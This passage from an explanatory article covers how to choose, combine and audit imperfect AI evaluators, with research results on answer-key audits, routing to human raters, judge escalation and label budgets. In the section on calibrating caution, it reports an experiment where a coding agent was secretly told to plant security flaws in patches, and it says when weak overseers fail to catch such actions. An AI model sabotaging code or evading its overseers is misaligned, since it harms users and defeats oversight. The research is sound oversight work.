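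The audit is impossible if no keys exist. It also fails if the errors that matter are too rare. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, 707 outputs include about 14 wrong ones, and even if B rejects all 14, its false-positive rate could be as high as 19%. Finally, the audit fails if B or the outputs it judges change too fast. If a policy is training on B's verdicts, auditing B every 25 steps of a 450-step run would take about 12,700 keys.

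### Buying only the keys that could change the choice

A team that only wants to know which evaluator is more accurate can skip every output on which they agree, because both would get the same score. If A and B make unrelated errors, they disagree on about 248 of 1,000 outputs, and B is right on 184 of those. If the team checks the disagreements in random order, it will have found B right on 124, half of the disagreements, after about 167 checks. A can then at most tie B on the 1,000 outputs.

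*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) develops this idea for AI reviewers that read another model's draft answer and either keep or replace it. Its main example shows why a reviewer's own accuracy is a poor guide. Two models each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, then reviewed a third model's drafts, 786 of which were correct.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Right at the end |
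|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

One reviewer ended with 51 fewer correct answers than the other, mostly because it overturned far more right answers, and it left the answers worse than the unreviewed drafts. The reviewers saw the drafts' justifications as well as their answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an answer from the effect of the argument for it. But it shows that B's 92%, if measured in one role, may not hold in another.

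The audit looks for the procedure that gets the most answers right on a fixed batch, where the procedures are to keep the drafts or to use one particular reviewer throughout. It works as follows:

1. For each procedure, work out how far ahead each rival could finish. This is the rival's lead on items with keys plus the most it could gain on the rest.
2. Stop if, for some procedure, no rival could finish ahead by more than a tolerance set in advance.
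3. Otherwise, take the procedure closest to passing that test and buy the key expected to do most to reduce its rivals' possible leads. Then repeat.

Suppose one reviewer's final answers to four questions are 5, 12, 7 and 30, and another's are 5, 15, 9 and 30. Their scores can differ only on the second and third questions. If the correct answer to the second is 12, the first reviewer leads by one and the other can at best tie, so the team can choose the first reviewer without checking the third question. If the correct answer is 20, both reviewers are wrong and the team needs to check the third question too.

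Bui and Mai tested the audit on saved answers, with a tolerance of one percentage point. The table shows the average number of keys needed.

| Order of buying keys | 700 multiple-choice questions | 256 numerical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 599.0 | 247.7 |
| Best simple order, chosen on separate data | 239.2 | 159.2 |
| Targeted audit | 222.7 | 157.3 |
| Fewest possible, in hindsight | 145.2 | 118.0 |

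Most of the saving on the multiple-choice questions came from skipping those on which all the procedures agreed, which is easy to do without the full method. On the numerical reports, an existing method that reduces uncertainty about which procedure is best needed only 154.3 keys. On new multiple-choice questions, the procedures chosen by the audit were 2.94 points more accurate than those chosen by the reviewers' own scores, but there was no difference on new numerical reports.

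The guarantee holds for any values of the missing keys, but it covers only the audited batch, assumes that the keys are right, and concerns only which procedure is better. In a third test, Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two gave the same figure in 43 reports, and checking the other five proved that they were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each was right in only eight, and that the figure they shared was wrong in 35 of the 43 reports.

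### Sending uncertain cases to another evaluator

Using A and B together can improve on B alone only if the team can tell when to trust A instead. One common signal is B's confidence. Suppose B is right on 65% of the tenth of its verdicts where it is least confident and on 95% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 92%. If A is right on 80% of the outputs in that tenth, sending them to A raises overall accuracy to 93.5%. If A also does poorly on them and is right on only 60%, overall accuracy falls to 91.5%. About 135 keys from that tenth would usually be enough to detect A's 15-point advantage in the first case.

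Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of routing at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Human raters and an AI rater with web search judged whether 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini model were accurate. The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched the most common one. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

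The less accurate evaluator was therefore still useful. Jain and colleagues say this was because the AI rater's confidence was fairly well calibrated and human accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI found hard. They picked the cutoff from among those that performed best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new data.

They also tried giving people the AI rater's research on the uncertain sentences. Showing its reasoning and verdict made people more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. With this help, routing reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, routing without assistance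 reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

Escalation applies the same idea to a cheap judge and an expensive one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. GPT-6 costs 277 times as much per judgment. JEV's verdict was accepted when its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination escalated 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new and harder sets of questions, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

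The threshold has to be set using labeled items of the same kind. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious rule that allows for sampling error reduced the risk to about 5%. Setting a threshold takes far less work than characterizing JEV in full, because the labels are needed only to find where its confidence becomes reliable.

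On some material, an evaluator's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better one was. When Li and colleagues asked JEV to spot false statements in long responses without any reference text, it was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Two GPT models were not meaningfully more accurate and were even more confident.

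Some methods choose thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) does this for a series of judges, each of which escalates the cases it is unsure about. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the guarantee fails when a judge has more than two options, but a two-stage version restores it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step in which an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again before passing the case to a person. In the first two papers, the guarantee concerns agreement with human verdicts, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the humans also make.

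### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A team with a fixed budget can also ask how to split it between evaluators and answer keys. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this question for training. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a label from a small, error-prone model costs 10 cents. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best mix at each budget, averaged over three tasks with yes-or-no answers.

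| Budget | Share of labels that should be cheap | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | none | 87% |

With very little money, the team can't buy enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so it should buy only cheap ones. With a lot of money, cheap labels only hinder training. With a budget in between, cheap labels teach the model roughly what the task is, and correct labels refine that understanding. At $257, it is best to spend roughly half the money on each kind, which buys nine cheap labels for every correct one.

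More capable students need fewer labels. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after training on ten correct examples, the fewest its training service allowed. For such a student, the choice between A and B may hardly matter if the team can write a few dozen keys. However, the models already largely understood the tasks from pretraining, and Mallen and Belrose did not test tasks that require more than 99% reliability or long written answers.

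A few good labels can also be used to produce many cheap ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 human preference labels and used it to label the remaining data. Training on the classifier's labels worked better than training on human labels alone until the number of human labels reached somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500.

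For measurement, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives how to divide the budget between a cheap judge's scores and expensive reference labels:

reference labels / judge scores per system = √(number of systems × price of a score × calibration variance / (price of a label × sampling variance)).

The calibration variance reflects how loosely the judge's scores follow the reference labels, and the sampling variance reflects how much the outputs differ from one another. If a score costs a sixteenth as much as a label and the two variances are equal, a team measuring one system should buy one label for every four scores. With four systems, it should buy one label for every two scores per system, because all the systems share the same labels. In the paper's experiment, labeling about 17% of the judged outputs would have given the greatest precision, but only 5% had reference labels. The experiment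 still ranked systems correctly 94% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything.

Mixing a cheap rater with an expensive one isn't always worthwhile. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the benefit depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are, how unevenly they are spread across items, and how much the expensive rater's verdicts vary. If the errors cluster on recognizable items, the team can send those items to the expensive rater.

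### Adjusting caution after each mistake

A team may be able to limit the harm from imperfect evaluators without measuring their error rates at all, if it learns of each mistake soon afterwards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, consider an AI agent that proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker evaluators, called overseers, also score every action. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

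usefulness − caution × penalty.

After each action, the system observes the loss, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and updates its caution:

new caution = old caution + step size × (loss − target rate).

With a target rate of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises caution by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful action. Caution can't keep rising, because above some level the system always picks the safe default. In the long run, then, at most one action in 20 can be harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that after any number of actions,

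harmful share ≤ target rate + [(highest caution needed − starting caution) / step size + 1] / number of actions.

If the highest caution needed is 3 and the system starts at 0, the last term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.1 points after 10,000. The bound holds even if the situations change or an adversary chooses them, and the team doesn't need to know how often the overseers are wrong.

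It does need the default to be safe, and the overseers must score every harmful action differently from the default. A harmful action with the same scores as the default has zero penalty, so no amount of caution rules it out. If harmful actions offer at most 1 unit of extra usefulness and have a penalty of at least 0.5, a caution of 2 is enough to exclude them all. Scoring errors that add up to 0.1 across the overseers could reduce that minimum penalty to 0.3 and raise the required caution to 3.3. Errors that add up to 0.25 could remove the protection altogether.

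The third requirement is that somebody observes the true loss after each action. A bounded delay in reporting, or random noise that averages to zero, adds only an error that shrinks over time, but the error from a consistent bias persists. For example, if half of the harmful actions go unreported, the system will hold the reported rate of harm at 5% while the true rate is 10%. The method therefore replaces an audit beforehand with reliable reports afterwards, so it doesn't help with work that nobody can ever check.

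In the main experiment, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. The experimenters secretly instructed it to plant a security flaw in about half of the most thorough patches. Ten calls to a weaker model served as the overseers. The system chose a flawed patch in 5.0% of cases with a target of 5%, in 17.0% with a target of 20%, and in 55.0% without oversight. But with the 5% target, it solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% for always choosing the default, so most of the agent's extra ability was lost. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it limits a long-run rate and reacts only after harm has occurred.

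### Errors that both evaluators make

Choosing between A's verdict and B's can't help when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 16 outputs in 1,000, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would be right 98.4% of the time. If A also makes all 80 of B's mistakes, a perfect rule would be right 92% of the time, the same as B alone.

Evaluators with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took JEV's most confident errors on seven sets of graded criteria and had three language models judge the same items. They gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Escalation misses these errors because it keeps the first judge's confident verdicts. Combining JEV with another judge therefore saved money but added little accuracy, and a panel of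 judges was never significantly more accurate than its best member. Li and colleagues found similar overlap with a much stronger second judge, GPT-6. When JEV was fully confident, the two were both right or both wrong on all but two of 2,332 items.

Some of these shared errors are errors in the answer key. When a person rechecked 26 factual answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had supposedly misjudged, the evidence did not support the original label for 24. Other pairs of evaluators complement each other. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), a trained router divided articles between two language models and left uncertain articles to experts. This saved about 42% of the cost of expert labels, compared with 14% and 8% for the two models used separately, at a similar error rate.

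To find out which case it is in, a team has to use some of its keys on outputs where the evaluators agree, which an audit of disagreements never checks. About 2% of these agreements are wrong if A and B make unrelated errors, and about 9% are wrong if A shares all of B's mistakes, so 100 keys would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart.
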